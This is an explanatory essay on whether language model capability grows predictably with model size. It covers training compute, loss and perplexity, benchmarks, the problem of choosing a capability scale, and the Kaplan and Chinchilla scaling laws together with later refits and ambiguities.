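# Does AI capability grow predictably with model size? What experiments and proofs can show

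## How language models are trained, enlarged and tested

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents run on such models. Since about 2020, developers have improved them partly by enlarging them, which means using more adjustable numbers inside the model, more training text and more computation. The gains have been regular enough that many people expect the next enlargement to bring similar gains. Some make the stronger claim that capability (what a model can do) rises predictably with size, perhaps in a straight line, and that someone has proved this or could prove it.

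Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, who did most to spread the idea that AI capability grows predictably with model size, made a narrower claim in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many networks of different sizes and concluded that performance "improves smoothly and predictably" as size, data and computation grow together. By performance they meant error at predicting text. Whether a model with a smaller error can also solve an equation or repair a program is a separate question.

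### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. The function takes a stretch of text as input and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are the common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks that software first splits the text into. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The amount of data, D, is the number of tokens in the training text.

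*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes training as one step repeated many times, starting from random parameters. In each step, the network receives a passage and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position. A formula turns those probabilities into a single number that measures how badly the network predicted the real text. The training software then works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter that number. It shifts all the parameters slightly to make the passage more probable, without anyone writing grammar or arithmetic into the network by hand.

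Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations all this takes. For a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, Kaplan and colleagues give a short derivation. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token, so a forward pass costs about 2N operations per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, another 4N. That makes 6N per token, and for the whole training run:

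C ≈ 6 × N × D

Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind built in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ operations. A machine performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need almost nineteen years. The formula leaves out some smaller costs, but not by much: when Chinchilla's developers, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in detail for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, their totals came to between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. (Some newer networks use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. For those, N in the formula has to be the fraction in use.)

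"Bigger" can thus mean more parameters, more data or more compute, and "scale" covers all three. Two models can match on one of these and differ on the others. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has the same number of parameters as Chinchilla, but according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) it trained on 15 trillion tokens, which by the same formula took more than ten times the compute. A graph of models by parameter count alone would put the two at the same point.

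Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test how to divide a fixed amount of compute between N and D. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute but had a quarter as many parameters and more than four times as much training text. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large and varied test collection. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has since become a rule of thumb, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because a smaller model costs less to run.

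The recipe is everything else about training: the network's architecture, the mixture of texts, the settings, and the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting parameters. The recipe differed slightly even between Gopher and Chinchilla. Chinchilla used a newer optimiser and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues found in smaller models that switching to the newer optimiser alone lowered the error.

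### Loss and perplexity

The number that training pushes down is the loss: the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token, and suppose a model gives these (invented) probabilities to the three words after the first:

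| Text so far | Next token | Probability given to it | Minus natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.20 | 1.609 |

The last column adds up to 4.605, and dividing by three gives a loss of 1.535. If further training doubled the probability of "chocolate" to 0.40 and changed nothing else, the loss would fall to 1.304.

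Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 1.535 gives a perplexity of e^1.535, or 4.64. This is equivalent to spreading probability evenly over a hypothetical 4.64 tokens at each step. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary used by Kaplan and colleagues would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8.

If the logarithms are taken to base 2, the same sum gives the number of bits a compression program needs to store the text with the model's help, as Greene shows. The three words above would take 6.6 bits. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, can therefore describe the core of modern AI as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes loss as a common measure of progress for AI developers.

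Researchers normally measure loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training. Kaplan and colleagues held out 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes OpenAI's published measurements, which cover 13 models on one fixed set of the company's own code. Losses on different kinds of text, such as code and novels, are not directly comparable. Loss also depends on the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, because longer tokens are harder to guess and there are fewer of them to average over. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, counts this among the main obstacles to comparing models from different companies. One remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes of text instead of the number of tokens, as Hoffmann and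 colleagues did for the Pile.

Loss also has a minimum above zero, because no model, however large, can always predict the next word. Many words can follow "I really like", for example.

### From a base model to a released one

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may write more questions, because its training text also includes lists of questions.

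Developers make a base model usable through post-training, which usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of these methods, DeepSeek rewarded its base model V3 using only fixed rules, such as checking whether the final answer matched the known one or whether its code ran.

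*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during reinforcement learning. The number of parameters, N, stayed at 671 billion throughout, so a scaling curve that plots performance against N could not have shown the improvement.

Pretraining loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning because it measures the model before that stage of training, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. (This is the Kaplan of the 2020 paper, now chief science officer at Anthropic.) For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 and 149 for them and credits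 much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

Capability also depends on the compute a model uses when it answers. A "reasoning" model writes out many intermediate steps before its final answer, and these require operations that C, the training compute, does not include. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 experts, finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and this extra computation, whereas earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

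### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. One of the most widely used, MMLU, consists of exam-like multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school chemistry to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. Hoffmann and colleagues report accuracies of 43.9% for GPT-3, 60.0% for Gopher, 67.6% for Chinchilla and an estimated 89.8% for human experts.

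Benchmark scores and loss often improve together, but they measure different things. Loss averages over every token of ordinary text, most of which has nothing to do with benchmark subjects such as chemistry or law. It also depends on the exact probability the model gives each token, while a typical benchmark records only whether the answer is right. Suppose a model picks the option with the highest probability, and gives the correct one 0.4. It answers correctly if the three wrong options get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them gets 0.5. The correct option contributes the same amount to the loss in both cases.

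A model can also be capable despite having a high loss. The loss is infinite if the model gives zero probability to even one token that appears in the test text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model would have infinite perplexity but could still be as capable as one likes.

A milder version of this occurs with two real models, Chinchilla and Gopher. Chinchilla had lower loss than Gopher on every subset of the Pile, including the one of mathematics problems, and scored higher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. It did worse on four, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%. That test has only about a hundred questions, so the gap may well be due to chance, which is a reason not to read much into any single score.

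A model's test score depends on the scoring rule as well as the questions. A model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning got 71.0% on the AIME when each attempt was scored separately, and 86.7% with majority voting, which scores only the most common answer from many attempts.

A benchmark score is an imperfect measure of capability. Test questions may have leaked into the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues warn of this when comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, because Chinchilla trained on more text and its training data was therefore more likely to include test passages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice because real tasks are messier than test items.

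### Power laws and logarithmic axes

Claims about scaling usually rest on graphs, and the look of the graph depends on its axes. A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies another by a fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues found one between parameters and loss, for models with ample data: each doubling of N multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Their fitted formula gives these values:

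| Parameters | Loss | Fall from the row above | Logarithm (base 10) of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.016 | | 0.604 |
| 10 million | 3.371 | 0.645 | 0.528 |
| 100 million | 2.830 | 0.541 | 0.452 |
| 1 billion | 2.376 | 0.454 | 0.376 |

On ordinary axes, the loss drops steeply as model size increases, then flattens. If the billion-parameter model is one metre from the left edge of the graph, the models with 100 million, 10 million and 1 million parameters are at ten centimetres, one centimetre and one millimetre. The curve is nearly level across most of the graph.

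On a logarithmic axis, equal multiplications cover equal distances, so the step from 1 million to 10 million is as wide as the step from 100 million to 1 billion. When both axes are logarithmic, the four points fall on a straight line because each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the logarithm of the loss by the same amount, 0.076, as the last column shows. That number is both the exponent of the power law and the steepness of the line.

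The straight line and the flattening curve show the same data. A reader who sees only the line can easily miss that each step along it requires ten times as many parameters as the one before and lowers the loss by less.

Researchers call such relations scaling laws, but the "law" is a pattern in measurements. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) caution in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that the exponents are not necessarily universal and can change with how a network learns or how the data is prepared. A mathematical proof, by contrast, guarantees that a conclusion holds if certain assumptions do. If an assumption fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the proof no longer gives any reason to believe it.

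Lavie and colleagues describe similar proofs about training. For some networks with far more parameters than training examples, mathematicians have shown that the usual step-by-step adjustment of parameters reaches the lowest possible loss on the training data, or close to it. Chinchilla trained well with twenty tokens for every parameter, which puts it outside that condition if each token counts as an example.

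## What it means for progress to be predictable or linear

"AI progress is linear" can mean any of four things:

1. Capability rises by the same amount with every added parameter, so a billion extra parameters help a large model as much as a small one.
2. Capability rises by the same amount whenever developers multiply the number of parameters by the same factor, such as two or ten.
3. Excess loss follows a power law, so it falls along a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Excess loss is the loss minus the irreducible loss, which is the part that, according to a fitted formula, no amount of scale removes.
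4. Capability rises by the same amount every year.

Any one of these can be true while the other three are false. The table gives invented figures for four models, including their scores out of 100 on four tests. For now, we assume that points on each test are a sound measure of the skill it tests.

| Parameters | Released | Excess loss | Translation | Coding | Law | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
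| 1 billion | 2020 | 1.000 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 billion | 2022 | 0.800 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| 4 billion | 2023 | 0.640 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| 8 billion | 2026 | 0.512 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 75 |

The translation score rises by 10 points per added billion parameters, but unevenly per doubling (10, 20, then 40 points) and per year. The coding score rises by 20 points per doubling, so each added billion parameters brings 20 points at first, then 10, then 5. The law score rises by 10 points a year, but by 20, 10 and then 30 points with successive doublings. The chess score follows none of these patterns, even though excess loss shrinks by a fifth with each doubling, as a power law requires. The power law could also fail while every test score stayed the same, for example if the largest model's excess loss were 0.600.

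Measurements of real models support versions of the second and fourth claims. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one numerical scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year. Capability also rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of training compute, which the paper used instead of parameter count. Within three families of Llama models, each built with a single recipe, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units on average. Capability can rise steadily both over time and with the logarithm of compute if developers multiply compute by a similar factor every year. Neither pattern supports the first claim, because when each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain, each added operation brings less than the one before.

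(Learning theorists use "linear rate" for something else again, an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. On ordinary axes that is a curve.)

### Degrees of predictability

In the weakest sense, progress is "predictable" if somebody has found a curve that fits past data, but several different curves usually fit. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially* (2026) tries exponential curves, S-shaped curves (sigmoids) and flexible piecewise curves to describe how capability depends on release date. A sigmoid grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off. The standard sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), equals 0.0180 at x = −4, where the exponential eˣ equals 0.0183. At x = 2, the sigmoid equals 0.88 and the exponential equals 7.4. Noisy data from the early stretch would therefore fit either curve, although the two give very different forecasts.

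Forecasting a result before anyone has trained the larger model is harder than fitting a curve afterwards, because the forecaster can't choose a curve to suit the outcome. Ho and colleagues reconstructed such a forecast by drawing a line through the leading models up to September 2024, a date they picked in hindsight as a hard case. The line slightly underestimated the following year's results, probably because reasoning models arrived just then. They also forecast that the best model should reach about 4.4 units by October 2028, up from 2.65 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

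The most demanding version of predictability is a forecast with a stated error range, later scored against the result. One success proves little, but over many forecasts, 90% ranges should contain the result about nine times in ten and be narrow enough to rule some results out. Forecasters often calculate ranges around a trend line by assuming that the trend will hold, which can make the ranges far too narrow. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. When they allowed the line to bend once, the best fit had a bend in April 2024, with gains of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after, both outside that range.

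A forecast also has to specify what it predicts. An average over many tasks is easier to predict than a single ability, because surprises on individual tasks partly cancel out. Suppose a test has ten tasks, and each doubling of model size lets a model solve one more. The average score rises by 10 percentage points per doubling, but performance on each task jumps from total failure to total success, and the average doesn't show when a given task will make that jump.

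*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition. That average hardly helps to predict whether the model will solve a particular problem, even if one problem is known to be easy and another hard. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 test questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, and used the ratings to predict which questions a model would get right. Their predictions were better than those of standard methods, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks. Individual successes can therefore be partly predictable, given information that an average score leaves out.

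Models with similar scores on a broad index can still differ greatly on a particular test. In data from the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 mini both score about 144 on the Epoch Capabilities Index at their high reasoning settings. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o3 scored 10% and GPT-5 mini 20%.

### Whether capability has units

So far, we have assumed that a point on a test represents the same amount of capability anywhere on the scale. Whether that is justified depends on the type of scale. An ordinal scale only ranks things by how much of some quality they have. On an interval scale, equal differences in score also represent equal differences in that quality. Celsius is an interval scale because the step from 1° to 2° is as large as the step from 2° to 3°, although 2° is not twice as hot as 1°. You can change the zero and unit of an interval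 scale, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but you can't stretch one part relative to another. You can stretch an ordinal scale in any way that keeps the order.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, describes measurement as a mapping from a relation between things to a relation between numbers. For AI systems, the relation might be "is at least as capable as". If that is all there is to represent, any numbers in the right order will do. This leads to an argument against calling capability growth linear:

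1. Most capability scores fix only an order.
2. Any steadily rising curve can become a straight line if someone relabels the vertical axis and keeps the order.
3. When only the order is fixed, the new labels are as good as the old ones.
4. So "capability rises linearly" adds nothing to "capability rises", unless someone fixed the units independently.

The second premise is simple mathematics. If a score goes 1, 4, 9, 16 in successive years, taking the square root of each score gives 1, 2, 3, 4. If capability follows a rising function f of time, applying the inverse of f to every score gives time itself, which rises in a straight line. Rescaling can also turn a straight line into an exponential.

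The first premise depends on how people build benchmarks. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, which has 300 problems, so a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems require. A different choice of problems would have made the same improvement look larger or smaller.

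The size of a step also depends on the measure. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 (June 2023), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 have index values of 122, 130, 138 and 146, which makes three nearly equal steps. On a mock version of the AIME, the same models scored 1%, 7%, 53% and 84%, so the steps were 6, 46 and 31 percentage points. Both measures put the models in the same order.

The following table shows how relabelling can change real results. The third column gives ability as Ho and colleagues estimated it, and the fourth gives an exponential of it, exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58). They fitted this formula to predict a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a set success rate.

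| Model | Released | Ability | Exponential of ability (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 | 8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 46 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 108 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 181 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but which advance was larger depends on the column. The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 is more than three times as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5 in ability (0.47 against 0.14), but only about half as large in minutes (38 against 73). By December 2024, models had covered 65% of the total rise in ability but 24% of the rise in minutes, so only a graph of minutes would show a surge in 2025.

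Benchmark scores cannot show which column is right. Ho and colleagues calculate a model's expected score on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the standard sigmoid given earlier, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness with which scores rise. If we write A for e^C and E for e^D, the same formula becomes A^α / (A^α + E^α), which predicts the same score for every model on every benchmark. When C rises in a straight line, A rises exponentially, and both descriptions fit any set of benchmark scores equally well.

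The argument does not affect the power law for loss, because loss is defined in terms of probabilities, and nobody chose that definition to make the graph straight. Parameters, money and minutes of human work also have units that do not depend on the shape of the graph. The problem arises again only when someone treats equal steps in one of these quantities as equal steps in capability.

### The case against a capability axis, and the replies

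In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) argues that every current measure of general AI capability has this problem. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, the sizes of the steps depend on the scoring function, the assumed curve that links capability to benchmark scores. With the standard sigmoid, going from 88% to 98% on a benchmark counts for almost as much as going from 50% to 88%. With a function that is straight between 0% and 100%, the gain from 88% to 98% counts for only about a quarter as much as the other. Ho and colleagues found that the two functions fitted the data about equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores.

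Lewis's second worry is that the tests change along with the models. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, around the same time as reasoning models. If the new tests separate reasoning models more sharply than the old tests separated earlier ones, steady progress could look like a speed-up. He says his evidence for this possible explanation is far from conclusive.

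A reader replied under the post that the worry could be tested by refitting the index with other common scoring functions and seeing whether the speed-up survives. Lewis expects that it would. He would count a failure as strong evidence against the trend, but would not take success as confirmation. This is reasonable, because common scoring functions resemble one another over the middle range of scores, so agreement among them shows only that the trend does not depend on small details. Each also applies the same curve shape to every benchmark, whether it tests chess puzzles or programming. If the shape may change steadily as benchmarks get harder, the same scores can fit a straight trend or a bent one. Ho and colleagues did not carry out the full test in their paper. They compared how well their two functions fitted the scores, but did not compare the resulting trends. They did refit the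 model on 100 random selections of benchmarks, and the yearly gain stayed close to 0.55 units, with a median of 0.54. That is good evidence that no handful of benchmarks produces the trend, but every refit used the same sigmoid.

Another reply is that people can do more than rank systems by capability, and Lewis grants this. Most people would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States, though democracy has no natural unit. Similar judgments rule out absurd scales for AI capability, such as one that raises the index to the 250th power. Lewis also uses them against the exponential axis. If capability doubled every six months, the gain of the past seven months would always exceed everything achieved before them, which he finds implausible. Someone who thinks recent models really are that much better can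 reject his intuition, and no score can settle the disagreement. Such judgments can exclude extreme scales, but they are too rough to establish that two modest steps are equal.

Thermometers offer a more hopeful comparison. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so early thermometers gave different readings between their fixed points, and scientists improved the instruments and the theory together until they had a better scale. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) stresses that many units rest on consensus about reference points, such as the freezing and boiling of water. AI researchers could agree on reference points too, and Epoch AI has already set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It describes its scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. But two fixed points set only the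 zero and the size of the unit. They do not make the steps equal, just as marking freezing and boiling on a glass tube does not make the liquid expand evenly. Lewis adds that thermometer readings differed only slightly, while some measures of AI capability show linear growth and others exponential growth.

Forecasting doesn't require a scale with equal units. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the next model's ability will lie between 2.8 and 3.2, and it turns out to be 3.0. Converting all three numbers to the exponential axis changes their spacing but leaves the result inside the range, and so would any other conversion that preserves their order. The choice of axis still matters when the forecaster extends a straight line to make the prediction, but the outcome then shows whether that axis was useful.

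Claims that progress is steady or accelerating assume that every point on the scale represents the same amount of capability. Epoch AI reports that the best models improved by about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. If the later points represented only half as much capability as the earlier ones, capability would have grown at about the same pace throughout.

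## How prediction error falls as models grow

Researchers looking for regular patterns in scaling have mostly measured loss, because it has a fixed definition that they can't adjust to fit a curve. The search for such patterns is older than large language models. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 1994 paper by Cortes and others, which modelled a neural network's error as a power law in the amount of training data, plus a constant.

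### From more data to larger models

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, carried out the largest test up to that time, at the Chinese technology company Baidu. They cut each training set into portions, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the network size that did best on each portion. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time. In every field they tried, error fell as a power of the amount of data, but the exponents differed greatly:

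| Task | Exponent | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 39,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Image recognition | 0.309 | 9 times |

(The last column follows from the exponents, if the power law continues that far. "Error" means loss in the first two rows and the share of wrong outputs in the others.)

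The image networks had between 89,000 and 121 million parameters, and the speech networks between 95,000 and 193 million. Changing a network's design moved the whole curve up or down but hardly altered its steepness. For character prediction, a different optimiser lowered the loss by about 5% but changed the exponent only from 0.094 to 0.095.

The power law fit only the middle of each curve. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the image networks did little better than guessing. The networks with the most data tended to have higher error than the power law predicted. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor settings, and usually closed much of the gap by adjusting them. That was sensible engineering, but it weakens the evidence for the power law, because results tuned with the law as a guide are not an independent test of it.

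Hestness and colleagues plotted error against data, and Kaplan and colleagues, using only text, also plotted it against model size and compute. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, and their training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Besides the exponent of 0.076 for parameters, they found exponents of 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, when compute is divided optimally between model size and data. A tenfold increase therefore cuts the loss by 16% for parameters, 20% for data and 11% for compute. The figure for parameters holds only when data is plentiful, and the figure for data only when the model is large enough, since a larger model gains little if it has too little text to learn from. The proportions of the network mattered much less, and a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one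 with 48 narrower layers.

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their own laws must fail somewhere. All three predict that the loss shrinks towards zero, which is impossible for real text. The laws for data and compute also contradict each other. If compute is spent as recommended, the amount of data grows only as about the 0.26 power of compute. Under the law for data, the loss can then fall only as about the 0.03 power of compute, but under the law for compute it falls as the 0.05 power. If both trends continued, the loss would eventually drop below the level that the data allows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters, give or take about a factor of ten.

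### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their results contradicted the earlier advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended using ten times the compute to train a model about 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times.

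Hoffmann and colleagues blamed part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues on one training setting. Training software usually makes smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of a run, which lowers the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had scheduled this reduction for a single fixed length of training, so a loss measured partway through was higher than it would have been in a run planned to stop there. Later researchers found further causes, including how each team counted parameters and compute. These differences in method largely explain why the estimated exponent for the best model size at a given amount of compute fell from 0.73 to about 0.50.

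Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted one formula to all their runs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the data.

E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. Researchers estimate it as the level towards which the fitted curve flattens, rather than measuring it directly.

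A / N^α is the size term, the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. It would remain even if the model had unlimited training text.

B / D^β is the data term, the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. A larger model does not reduce it.

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16, which add up to a loss of about 1.94. If we keep the data fixed and change only the model size, only the size term changes:

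| Parameters | Size term | Fall from the row above | Fall per added billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.1827 | | |
| 70 billion | 0.0835 | 0.0992 | 0.0016 |
| 700 billion | 0.0382 | 0.0453 | 0.00007 |

Each tenfold increase in model size reduces the size term to 46% of its previous value, so it lowers the loss by 46% as much as the previous increase did. The pattern is regular but far from linear in size. An added billion parameters helps, on average, about 22 times as much in the first tenfold increase as in the second. Starting from 7 billion parameters, enlarging the model without more data could lower the loss by at most 0.1827, and the first hundredfold increase would bring almost four fifths of that.

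### How researchers fit the curve

To find the five constants, Hoffmann and colleagues started with trial values and calculated the loss that the formula gives for each run. They then adjusted the constants to shrink the gaps between the logarithms of the calculated and measured losses. Their measure of the total gap gives large misses less weight than ordinary least squares would, so that a few unusual runs do not dominate the fit. This kind of search can stop at values that no small change improves, even when better values exist elsewhere, so they repeated it from 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

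The formula has no terms for the training method, so researchers have to keep the method consistent. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same kind of network and the same mixture of text throughout, and no run went through the whole collection more than once. They did change some settings with scale, and they matched the planned decrease in learning rate to the length of each run. Planning the decrease for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one clearly raised the loss. So the curve describes what happens when developers enlarge a model and also adjust its settings competently.

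### A replication finds the fit faulty

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit of the published Chinchilla formula. They did not have the original data, so they estimated it from a published graph, reading each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They recovered 245 runs and used 240. The published formula fitted these runs badly.

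The first was that the paper rounds β to 0.28, while comments in its source file give 0.2849. For a typical training set of 100 billion tokens, this rounding raises the data term by about 13%. The second was that the search for the best constants stopped too early, because the software averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. The original researchers confirmed this.

The early stop also made the published error ranges much too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but the original study probably had fewer than 500.

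Their own fit is E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The size term barely changes: for 7, 70 and 700 billion parameters it is now 0.182, 0.081 and 0.037. The irreducible loss is higher, however, and Chinchilla's data term falls by about half, from 0.142 (with the unrounded β) to 0.075. The next table applies both formulas, with unrounded constants, to a model within the range of the experiments and to one about sixty times larger than any of them:

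| | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 2.531 | 1.795 |
| Refitted formula | 2.530 | 1.878 |

The original and refitted formulas agree to within a thousandth for the small model. For the large one, the original formula gives a loss below 1.817, which is the refitted formula's lower limit for a model of any scale.

The faulty fit also led to different advice about data. Compute is best divided when 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens, which happens when α times the size term equals β times the data term. For Chinchilla, the two products are 0.029 and 0.041 with the original constants, so the model should have been smaller and trained on more text, at about 70 tokens per parameter. With the new constants, both are 0.028, in line with the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla used.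 Hoffmann and colleagues had chosen that ratio with the help of two other methods, which estimate the best model size without the formula. The correction therefore didn't change the practical advice, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice also holds under other changes to the analysis.

### Why the data cannot rule out a bend

Even with these faults corrected, more than one curve fits the data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs by the standard procedure, then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. They extended all the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run and compared how much compute the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves required to reach the same loss. The most pessimistic curve required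 14 times as much as the most optimistic in the best case and 146 times as much in the worst.

Part of that spread arose because the standard procedure missed the best fit by 2% to 180%. Better fitting would reduce the spread but not eliminate it. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit but differed 75-fold in the compute they predicted would be required.

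These factors correspond to small differences in loss, because the curve is so flat at large scale. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, using ten times more compute than the trillion-parameter model above, with the increase divided evenly between size and data, lowers the loss from 1.878 to 1.858. An error of only 0.02 in a loss forecast is therefore equivalent to a tenfold error in compute. In the much smaller models of Kaplan and colleagues, the loss also varied by roughly 0.02 between runs that differed only in their random starting point. A developer may thus know fairly well what loss to expect from a huge model but have little idea how much compute a slightly lower loss would take.

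All the curves compared so far have the same general shape. Caballero and colleagues studied "broken" scaling laws, in which one power law gives way to another. With a single break, the formula is:

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

Here x is the quantity being scaled, y is the error, a is the floor and d is the position of the break. The exponent is c₀ when x is far below d, because the large bracket is then almost exactly 1, and c₀ + c₁ when x is far above d. The constant f sets how gradually the exponent changes.

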